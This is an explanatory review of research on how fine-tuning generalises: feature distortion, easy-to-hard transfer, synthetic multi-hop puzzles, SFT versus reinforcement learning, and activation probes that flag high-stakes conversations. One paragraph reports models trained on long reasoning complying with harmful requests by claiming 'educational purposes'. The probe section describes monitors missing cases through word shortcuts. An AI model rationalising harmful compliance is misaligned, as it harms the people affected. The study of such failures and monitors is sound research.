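*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes one way fine-tuning can do this kind of damage. An image classifier's earlier layers turn a picture into *features*, numbers that describe its content, and the last layer turns the features into an answer. Developers who adapt a pretrained network usually attach a new last layer with random values. They can then train all the layers, or use *linear probing*, which keeps the features fixed and trains only the last layer.

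A small invented example shows what can go wrong. Take a model with two inputs and the output

v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂).

The part in brackets is the pretrained feature, and v is the new last layer. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The fine-tuning data is narrow, so x₂ is 0 in every example.

- **Training only the last layer.** v rises to 2, and the output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is right for every input.
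- **Training everything, starting from v = 0.** v and b₁ rise together until v × b₁ = 2. Because x₂ is always 0, changing b₂ would not affect the training error, so b₂ stays at 1. With very small training steps, b₁² − v² also keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

Both models fit the training data perfectly. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the first gives the correct answer of 2 and the second gives 1.25. Training adapted the second model's feature and last layer to each other for the kind of input in the training data, so the last layer no longer suits the part of the feature that didn't change. Stopping early doesn't help, because v never gets closer to 2 than 1.25.

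Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with two linear layers. If u is a direction at right angles to all the training inputs, the gradient of the loss has no component along u, so the features change for inputs like the training data and stay the same along u. In experiments on ten distribution shifts, such as from photographs to sketches, they compared both methods with a combination that trains the last layer first and then all the layers:

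| Layers trained | Test data like the training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 59% |
| Last only | 83% | 66% |
| Last first, then all | about 86% | about 69% |

In the invented example, the combined method stops after the first stage, because v = 2 leaves no error to correct. In real networks, the second stage still changes the features, but 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

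The advantage of training only the last layer depends on good pretrained features and a large shift between training and test data. Training all the layers did better on shifted data when the features came from an older pretraining method, or when the test images closely resembled the training images. None of the ten shifts was from generated pictures to photographs. The explanation also doesn't transfer directly to the plant models, because Gemma and Qwen answer in text and don't need a new, randomly initialised last layer. Uneven changes to their features could still have hurt them, but it isn't clear that training the last layer first would have prevented this.

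Later studies disagree about whether to train the last layer before updating the whole model. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) examines models that many users train jointly and then adapt to their own data, and reports that training the last layer first preserved general knowledge better than the alternatives. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found this method ineffective in most of its tests, where training data was scarce and updating the whole model often lowered accuracy even after the last layer had been trained. *FACT* (2026), which studies how to choose a few images to label for fine-tuning, recommends training only the last layer in most cases.

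Other methods keep the whole model close to its pretrained state. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares several, including WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned model's parameters with the original's. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, another method, CAR-FT, raised CLIP's average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet from 59.1% to 62.5%, and its accuracy on ImageNet itself from 81.3% to 81.9%.

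## Language models trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones

Fine-tuning can damage what a model learned in pretraining, but if the model has already learned most of what a task requires, a few simple examples may be enough for it to use that knowledge. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) makes a hopeful case for this second possibility. The paper starts from the problem that hard questions are difficult to label. People who have or are studying for a doctorate can be wrong up to 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics problems, so training data at that level is expensive and contains many mistakes.

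They compared training on easy and hard questions by the *supervision gap recovered*:

share recovered = (E − U) / (H − U).

U, E and H are scores on hard test questions. U is the untuned model's score, E is its score after training on easy questions, and H, the ceiling, is its score after training on hard ones. If U is 40%, E is 54% and H is 55%, training on easy questions recovers 14/15, or 93%, of the gap between U and H.

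The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Dataset | Easy | Hard | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science, maths and computing) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia) | Combine 1–2 facts | Combine 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

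Besides education level and number of steps, Hase and colleagues measured hardness by experts' ratings, the kind of thinking required, and the lengths of the question and the answer. A seventh measure was how little probability smaller language models assigned to the correct answer. Training on easy questions recovered most of the gap on all of these measures.

Only the ARC figure is precise. The interval for StrategyQA runs from below zero to well above 100%, so the result is consistent with easy examples not helping at all. Some of the test questions may also have appeared in the models' pretraining data, which would make generalisation from easy to hard questions look better than it is.

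These figures come from putting eight or ten examples in the prompt, which Hase and colleagues also call fine-tuning. To update the model itself, they used 160 examples and QLoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. The share recovered stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but was lower on GSM8K.

The researchers think easy examples draw out knowledge that the model gained in pretraining. To check whether the examples do more than demonstrate the answer format, they tried prompts with trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the hardness of the examples, so format can't be the whole explanation.

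If a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, training on easy data more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions for the same money. Easy data also did better on MMLU when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. These error rates are plausible, since experts get about 90% on MMLU and at most 72% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The cost ratio is less well supported. Hase and colleagues point out that MMLU has about twice as many high-school questions as college ones, but that doesn't show what either kind cost to write.

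### Evaluators and answer-writers

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a second model on easy problems to judge answers instead of writing them. The paper uses MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and counts levels 1 to 3 as easy. The second model, called the *evaluator*, learns to predict whether each step of a solution is correct and, in some versions, whether the final answer is correct.

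The evaluator can help without further training of the answer-writer. The answer-writer produces many solutions to a problem, and each counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted according to the evaluator's scores. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34B model reached 52.5% on MATH, although it and the evaluator had trained only on easy problems. Plain majority voting over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%. The advantage of weighted over plain voting was larger on hard problems, and Sun and colleagues conclude from this that evaluators generalise from easy to hard problems better than answer-writers do.

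One plausible reason is that a hard solution consists of many steps, each of which may resemble a step in an easy one. The evaluator judges the steps one at a time, much as the AM-Parser labels single words and leaves a program to assemble the results. But the voting experiment shows only that an evaluator trained on easy problems is useful on hard ones. Measuring how much performance it loses would require comparing it with an evaluator trained on hard problems.

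The answer-writers did not do badly either. Across two model sizes and two training sets, fine-tuning on easy problems instead of all levels cost between 0.8 and 3.2 points on the whole test. For one 7B model, the scores can be split by difficulty:

| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions from all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Easy solutions only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
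| Easy solutions, then reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The model trained only on easy solutions did no worse on hard problems. Its total score was lower because it did worse on easy problems, probably as a result of having less training data overall.

In the bottom row, the model practised on problems of all levels, and the evaluator rewarded good solutions. Sun and colleagues emphasise that its total of 34.0% beat the 33.0% of the best earlier model trained on all levels. But reinforcement learning added 9.7 points on easy problems and only 1.1 (about three problems) on hard ones, so the evaluator's skill at judging hard solutions hardly improved the model's ability to write them.

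Gains were clearer on programming problems, though the starting scores were low. A 34B model trained on introductory problems solved 6.0% of interview-level problems and 1.0% of competition problems. When an evaluator, also trained on introductory problems, picked the best of 16 attempts, these figures rose to 10.7% and 3.0%.

### Difficulty measured by thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They measured difficulty with *item response theory* rather than human opinions. This method from educational testing estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. They treated language models as the students, using answers already recorded on a public leaderboard.

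The simplest version of the theory is the *Rasch model*. If model j has ability θⱼ and question i has difficulty βᵢ, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ)).

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers. When every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by difficulty gives essentially the same order as ranking them by how many models got them wrong.

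Kordi and colleagues also tried versions that allow for guessing or for questions that even the best models sometimes miss. One of these placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the scale, so they kept the simple version. To check the estimates, they tested two newer models that had not been used to make them, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest.

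They sorted six datasets by difficulty and cut each into ten bins of equal size, numbered from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest):

| Dataset | Content | Models | Questions | Questions per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 5,611 | 1,170 | 117 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 4,354 | 5,250 | 525 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 5,870 | 1,319 | about 132 |
| MMLU-Pro | Expert knowledge | 4,359 | 12,032 | about 1,203 |
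| MATH | Competition maths, level 5 only | 4,437 | 1,324 | about 132 |
| MuSR | Long stories such as murder mysteries | 4,433 | 756 | about 76 |

They then took seven instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned every parameter on one bin at a time. They tested each resulting model on the other nine bins and subtracted the model's score before this fine-tuning.

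Gains were largest in neighbouring difficulty bins and shrank with distance, sometimes until the fine-tuned model did worse than the untuned one. On MMLU-Pro, training Qwen2.5 14B on bin 0 worked well for the next few bins, but performance had dropped off by bin 5. The same happened in the other direction on BBH, where training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader pattern that fits this result, in which models solved a hard problem and then failed an easier one paired with it.

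The results varied greatly by dataset. On ARC, the gains were close to zero regardless of which difficulty bins were used for training and testing. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well between difficulty levels, while the Llama models mostly didn't.

Some of these results may have causes other than question difficulty. Kordi and colleagues left out two further datasets because training on bins of fewer than 55 questions produced no measurable learning. MuSR's bins are not much larger, so their size may have affected its results too. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions lowered every model's score, so the researchers replaced them where possible with correct solutions written by Qwen and Llama models. The hardest bins probably kept more of the original solutions, so poor results from training on them could be due to the style of the solutions as well as the difficulty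 of the questions.

### Why the studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies were too optimistic because they relied on human measures of difficulty. For example, three large models gave the wrong answer to a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving (it speeds up). That question is in the hardest bin, while an eighth-grade question about the effects of a dam is in the easiest. Most correlations between human measures and the Rasch difficulties were below 0.3, so a set of questions that are easy for people probably contains many that are hard for models. Training on that set would then cover a wider range of difficulty than the label "easy" suggests.

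This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found good transfer with their model-based measure. A decline can also appear when difficulty is defined partly by human results. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) combined results from people and models to rate difficulty and, according to Kordi and colleagues, also found the best transfer between questions of similar difficulty.

They also argue that sorting questions into two or three broad groups hides what happens at larger differences in difficulty. But when Hase and colleagues measured difficulty by length or with a model, they trained on roughly the easiest 30% of questions and tested on the hardest 30%. On a ten-bin scale, questions in those groups are five to nine bins apart, about the distance at which the gains on MMLU-Pro had faded. If transfer always failed at that distance, the group averages would have shown it.

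The choice of baseline matters more. Hase and colleagues mostly used a base model that had not learned to follow instructions. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K without examples and 56.2% with eight. Nobody learns arithmetic from eight examples, so most of the gain must come from showing the model how to use what it knew, and easy examples can do that nearly as well as hard ones. The models in the later study had already had this lesson. Some invented scores on hard questions show how much difference that makes:

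| Starting model | Untuned | Trained on easy | Trained on hard | Effect of easy training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 54% | 55% | +14 points | 93% |
| Instruction-following model | 55% | 54% | 56% | −1 point | −100% |

Both models score 54% after easy training, but one result looks like a success and the other like a failure. Training on hard questions barely helped on ARC either, so the near-zero gains from easy training there are weak evidence that easy data is worse than hard data. Kordi and colleagues also don't report a score for a model trained and tested on the same bin, because the questions would be identical. Without that score as a ceiling, one can't calculate the share recovered.

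A different baseline doesn't explain why the same model gains more on nearby bins than on distant ones. That part of the decline seems real, and Hase and colleagues found signs of it themselves. On college questions, high-school examples recovered 97% of the gap, eighth-grade examples 74% and third-grade examples 57%. The third- and eighth-grade questions came from ARC, which covers only science, so the change of subject may explain some of that decline.

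The training methods differ too. Examples in a prompt do not change the model's parameters, whereas five passes over a narrow set of questions can overwrite something useful. QLoRA's good results on three datasets suggest that updating a model need not do this, but 160 examples is little training. Separating these causes would require an experiment that applies both methods to base and instruction-following models, using the same bins and holding back part of each for testing.

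### Hard questions that are short and clean

Difficulty in these studies mostly differs from the complexity that made inputs hard for the parsers. The question about the rolling ball is short and clear, with no nested structure, yet it is among the hardest for models. The easiest bin of BBH includes "( not True ) and True and False", which combines three logical operators. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, though the MATH figure may be low partly because every problem in the sample is from the top difficulty level.

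Splitting GSM8K by number of solution steps comes closest to testing nesting depth, because the model trains on short solutions and is tested on long ones. Hase and colleagues also found weaker transfer with QLoRA on this split. Answers in ARC and MMLU are a single letter however hard the question is, whereas a parser given a more deeply nested sentence has to write a longer formula than any in its training data.

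The benchmarks also barely test the wording gap. MuSR's stories can run to 1,000 words, but its training and test stories are of the same kind, so it doesn't test whether a model trained on short texts can handle long ones. Nearly all the questions in both studies are self-contained and have one accepted answer. A model could transfer perfectly from third-grade science to college physics and still misread a user who leaves out information it needs.

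## Rule-generated puzzles and real multi-hop questions

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, studied a larger change of wording. They trained small language models on puzzles that a program writes from templates, then tested them on established sets of questions about Wikipedia articles. A *multi-hop* question requires combining facts from several places. Here is a template question next to a real one, which is slightly reworded:

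| | PhantomWiki (generated) | HotpotQA (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who is the friend of the child of Alvaro Smock? | Which towns, apart from Yodobashi, merged into the ward that gave a major Japanese electronics chain its name? |
| Steps | Find his children, then their friends | Identify the chain and the ward, then find the towns |
| Text to search | 25 articles about invented people | Wikipedia paragraphs, some of them irrelevant |

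Besides PhantomWiki, the researchers used GSM-∞, which generates arithmetic word problems, and two programs that generate puzzles, one about family trees and the other about liars and truth-tellers. They trained four models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 problems from one generator at a time. Scores rose on all five test sets, which include HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved most. After training on PhantomWiki, its F1 scores, which give partial credit for partly correct answers, rose by 56% to 131%.

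This is strong evidence that very plain data can help with real text, but the data was plainer in wording than in structure. PhantomWiki questions take one to nine steps, while HotpotQA's take two and MuSiQue's two to four, so the training set covered the depth of most test questions, unlike the training sets of COGS and SLOG. The models had also learned to read ordinary English in pretraining. Two of the test sets, 2WikiMultihopQA and SynthWorlds-RM, draw their questions from a database of linked facts, so they probably resemble the generated puzzles more than most users' questions would.

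### Learning from a model's own attempts

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes its own answers and learns from the rewards they receive. Kabra and colleagues used a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward R, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
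3. The program calculates the *advantage* of each solution, which is (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R) over the 16 solutions.
4. The update makes every token more probable in solutions with a positive advantage and less probable in those with a negative one. A cap removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than about 20% from its value when the model wrote the solution.

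Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the training set needs both easy and hard problems.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a written solution to copy. GSM-∞ supplies one for each problem, in sentences such as "Define elementary school in Riverton City as b; so b = 3." SFT makes every token of that solution more probable, including its odd phrasing, whereas GRPO rewards any solution that ends in the right number.

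Kabra and colleagues trained two models both ways on GSM-∞. The table gives accuracy on new GSM-∞ problems and F1 on HotpotQA:

| Model | Test | Untrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM-∞ | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM-∞ | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

They conclude that SFT brought no improvement on real questions. That fits the larger model, but the smaller one gained 0.04. Each HotpotQA score has a standard error of about 0.02, so this gain could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning clearly helped more. A synthetic score can also be a poor guide for choosing a training method. With the smaller model, SFT beat reinforcement learning on the generated problems but did worse on the real ones.

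The comparison covers only arithmetic problems and two very small models. The methods also had unequal resources. SFT used one solution for each of the 10,000 problems, while reinforcement learning used about 160,000 attempts.

### How much of the gain is formatting

The models had to put their final answer between two markers, and a model that forgets the markers gets no credit even if its reasoning is right. To measure this effect, Kabra and colleagues trained each model with a reward for using the markers, regardless of the answer. The table shows F1 on HotpotQA, with the GSM-∞ results from above for comparison:

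| Model | Untrained | Reward for format only | Reward for right answers on GSM-∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.48 | 0.47 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.02 | 0.43 | – |

Formatting explains much of the improvement in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which almost never got credit before fine-tuning. Kabra and colleagues attribute all of the other models' gains to better reasoning. This claim is too strong for Qwen3-1.7B, because the format reward alone produced 0.05 of its 0.07 gain on HotpotQA. It also added 0.03 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.01 on MuSiQue. Qwen3-0.6B therefore provides the best evidence for a transferable skill, because the format reward did little to raise its scores.

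Other checks support the idea that the models learned to combine facts. On new fictional worlds, where remembered facts are useless, accuracy rose throughout training, even on problems with more steps than any in the training set. Scores also rose on CofCA, a set of questions whose facts people altered so that models can't answer from memory. As training went on, the models' written reasoning on MuSiQue and CofCA contained more of the correct intermediate answers. This is weaker evidence, because the measure counts only whether an answer appears, so reasoning that mentions more names would also score higher.

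With the same method and 10,000 examples, models trained on real questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue still outperformed those trained on synthetic data, and scores on each dataset's test were highest after training on that dataset. Results were mixed for two larger models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Both already scored well before training, and limited computer memory restricted them to eight and four attempts per problem respectively, so the cause of the mixed results is unclear.

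### Whether SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

The difference between the two methods fits the findings of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the appearance of the images. Models trained with reinforcement learning coped with the changes, while those trained with SFT tended to memorise their training data. A little SFT beforehand also helped reinforcement learning by stabilising the format of the answers.

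Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked for the cause of such failures. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model succeeded 98% of the time. When told to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead, it never succeeded. The researchers then kept the new instructions but scored its answers by the old commands, and its success rate rose to 93%. The model could still play the game, but it ignored the instructions about which commands to use, which had never varied in training.

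They fixed this by giving the four directions new random names in each training example. They also tried training on written reasoning instead of bare answers. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates in percent:

| Training | Original puzzle | Numbers as commands | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
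| SFT on reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varied commands enabled models to handle new instructions, but harder puzzles required written reasoning. The win over reinforcement learning is less impressive than it looks, because that method had not worked well to begin with. A Llama model trained by reinforcement learning scored only 43% on the same puzzle even without any changes. Lin and colleagues also picked the best version of each model by its average score on these tests, which may inflate the scores for all of the methods.

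GSM-∞'s solutions all follow a single template, so they have the same weakness as the fixed commands. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more solutions and greater variety would help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse with one correct solution per problem, but came close with 39,000 correct solutions, the same number the model had produced during reinforcement learning. When about 98,000 incorrect solutions were added, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues suggest that incorrect solutions help because many of their steps are still right.

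The researchers attribute the effect of quantity to the variety of methods in the solutions. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, most of them rare, and larger training sets contained more of the rare methods. They also prove a result for a very simple network. Suppose each problem has K correct methods and a test problem can be solved by only one of them. After SFT, the network's error is on the order of 1/K³ if that method made up at least 1/log K of the training solutions, but the network is right at most half the time if the method made up 1/K or less. For K = 1,000, these thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%. With reinforcement learning, the network masters all K methods.

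Reinforcement learning may work less well in practice than the theorem suggests. The simple network starts out equally likely to use any of the methods, so it uses all of them during training. A pretrained model starts out much more likely to use some methods than others, and reinforcement learning can't reward a method the model never uses.

### Distance from the original model

Another explanation is that SFT changes the model more than GRPO does. Lin and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Huan and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning leaves a model closer to its starting point than SFT does. This is plausible because GRPO reinforces solutions that the model already produces some of the time, while SFT can train it on text that it would be very unlikely to produce. GRPO can also include a penalty for moving away from the original model, but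 Kabra and colleagues set it to zero, so if their models stayed close, the cause was learning from their own attempts.

Hou and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. Solutions from a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with reinforcement learning were better SFT data than solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B. The best small training set took 70% of its solutions from the Qwen2.5-7B model and 30% from Qwen3-14B, and the best large one used a 90/10 split.

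One of their tests suggests that part of the gap comes from formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the untrained model scored 9.2%, the model trained by reinforcement learning 45.7%, and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. Guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so the last model probably gave many answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read, which can look like a loss of reasoning ability.

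Lin and colleagues tested more directly whether distance from the original model matters, by adding penalties during SFT that kept the model close to its original state. The penalties helped with new instructions, but less than varied commands did, and they sometimes lowered scores on the original task and on harder puzzles. Distance therefore seems to matter, but less than the variety of the training data.

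These studies weaken the slogan, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The written reasoning that Lin and colleagues used came from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same task, as did most of the best data in Hou and colleagues' experiments. SFT can generalise about as well as reinforcement learning when it copies good, varied solutions, but it needs those solutions in advance. Reinforcement learning needs only questions and answers, which are usually all that a rule-based generator supplies.

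### Toy problems with rich solutions

SFT on simple puzzles can transfer if the solutions contain more than a template. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 20,000 solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The problems are trivial to generate, but a large model wrote the solutions, which include false starts, corrections and checks. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on a competition maths exam and from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions, while its score for following instructions fell from 64.2% to 61.3%. Training on short human-written solutions to real maths problems lowered the same model's scores on most tests, so the content of the solutions mattered more than how realistic the problems were.

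The transfer depended on the model. InternLM2.5-20B, which started out weaker, hardly improved at maths after training on Countdown. In another experiment, after training on long solutions to maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B gained little or got worse on every test, while the 14-billion-parameter version improved broadly. Kabra and colleagues tried SFT only on models of 1.7 billion parameters or fewer, so their weak SFT results may not generalise to larger models.

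Stopping training early can also make SFT look worse than it is. In Ren and colleagues' main experiment, scores on several unrelated tasks fell at first, then recovered and passed the original model's. With the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave better results on most tests than one pass over 20,000.

Training on long solutions also made models comply with harmful requests more often, frequently after reasoning that the answer would serve "educational purposes". The increase was much smaller when the researchers removed the exploratory reasoning and kept only the final solutions.

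### Tasks without a single right answer

A multi-hop question has the same answer however it is worded, but in other tasks the model has to learn the variety of human responses. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua used GRPO to train models to predict how people would reply to Reddit posts. They trained one model on 10,000 replies written by a language model and another on about 10,000 real ones. The reward, which measured how similar each predicted reply was to the reference, rose steadily on the synthetic replies but barely moved on the real ones.

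Each model was therefore trained and scored on a different kind of reply. The experiment shows that synthetic replies are easier to predict, but not how well a model trained on them would predict real users' replies. The difference fairly clearly arose because GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own, while human replies were less predictable and varied much more. For example, many people mocked the post, whereas the synthetic replies mostly agreed or disagreed for similar reasons.

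Real data alone did not solve the problem. In *HumanLM*, a larger study on six sets of real responses, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how well predictions matched what each person had expressed. The untrained model averaged 9.5 out of 100 and ordinary GRPO 10.3. SFT again did worst, at 6.5, perhaps because the model copied surface habits such as emojis. The average reached 13.2 when training also rewarded the model for correctly describing the person's views, feelings and way of communicating.

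### When reinforcement learning selects the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning can also fail to generalise because of cues in the training data. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* (2026) demonstrates this with models built for the purpose. The researchers first used SFT to train a model to behave as a mixture of several *policies* (ways of responding), each of which could depend on a tag in the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with one tag.

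Suppose a model follows policy A half the time and policy B the other half. Policy A solves only problems with a red tag, and policy B solves only those with a blue tag, so the model gets 50% right with either tag. Training on red-tagged problems rewards A and never B, so the model learns to always follow A. Its accuracy rises to 100% on red-tagged problems and falls to zero on blue-tagged ones, even though the questions are otherwise identical. In the actual experiment, training on either tag likewise reduced performance on the other to zero.

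Template questions contain many potential tags, such as invented names and repeated phrases. But Kabra and colleagues' models improved on real questions, so they evidently hadn't learned to reason well only when such tags were present. The tag experiment's set-up is deliberately simple, and its researchers say it may not resemble failures that arise naturally. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding right answers doesn't by itself make a model generalise, because two policies that do equally well on the training problems earn the same reward, even if only one of them works elsewhere.

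## Activation classifiers trained on synthetic conversations

Developers who deploy a chatbot may want to know when a conversation is high-stakes, for example because a user needs urgent medical advice. An *activation probe* is a cheap way to check. It is a small classifier whose input is the chatbot's *activations*, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Each layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. If aⱼ is the list for token j at one chosen layer, a linear probe gives the token the score

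w · aⱼ = w₁aⱼ₁ + w₂aⱼ₂ + …

and combines the scores of all the tokens into one, usually by averaging them. Training changes only the weights w, so it can't damage the language model's features, as fine-tuning did in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. But the probe can still rely on the wrong features.

Labelled real conversations are scarce for most of what developers want to detect, so developers usually have a language model write the training data. Even large training sets can be mostly synthetic. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors. The researchers constructed 76% of the transcripts synthetically from existing datasets.

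McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used GPT-4o to write their training examples. The first examples relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had the model generate situations and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. One high-stakes message complains about negligence at a construction site, and one low-stakes message is about where to have dinner. The researchers removed examples with middling stakes and others that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

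Probes trained on this data reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on six test sets, five of them made of natural text. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two high-stakes conversations score 0.9 and 0.6 and two low-stakes ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the high-stakes conversation scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

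A probe with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, it would catch 43 of them and raise 999 false alarms. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers discarded ambiguous conversations from the test sets too. The filtering did not remove every shortcut. For example, the probe flagged a harmless message about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without "emergency".

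### How many synthetic conversations a probe needs

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared probes for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the probes trained on 10 to 590 of them. The tests used 6,462 conversations from fourteen sources, including the four high-stakes sources that McKenzie and colleagues used for development.

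Checkervarty tried two kinds of prompt. The general prompt defined the concept and gave one example. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the tests, such as doctor–patient dialogues. The table shows AUROC for probes on Gemma 3 27B, averaged over the four generators:

| Concept | General prompt, 80 samples | General prompt, 590 samples | Detailed prompt, 80 samples | Detailed prompt, 590 samples | Ceiling |
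|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Instruction | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Probes trained on conversations from the test sources provide a ceiling for each concept. These ceilings are about the same for all three concepts, so the lower scores are due to the synthetic data.

For instruction-following, 80 conversations from the detailed prompt worked as well as 590 from the general one, but the extra detail made almost no difference for harmful replies. With the general prompt, more data could lower the score. Instruction-following probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B's conversations scored 0.78 with 80 samples and 0.71 with 590.

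A developer without real data would probably get somewhat lower scores than Checkervarty did. He wrote the detailed prompt knowing how the test sets had been built. With both prompts, he decided when to stop training by using between 290 and 1,908 labelled conversations from the same sources as the test sets.

To compare how quickly the probes learn, Checkervarty fitted a curve to each series of scores:

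A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^−k).

Here A(n) is the AUROC after n samples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k controls the curve's steepness. The *half-gain size* m is the number of samples that brings half the improvement, since n = m makes the denominator 2. The median half-gain size was 22 samples for high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction.

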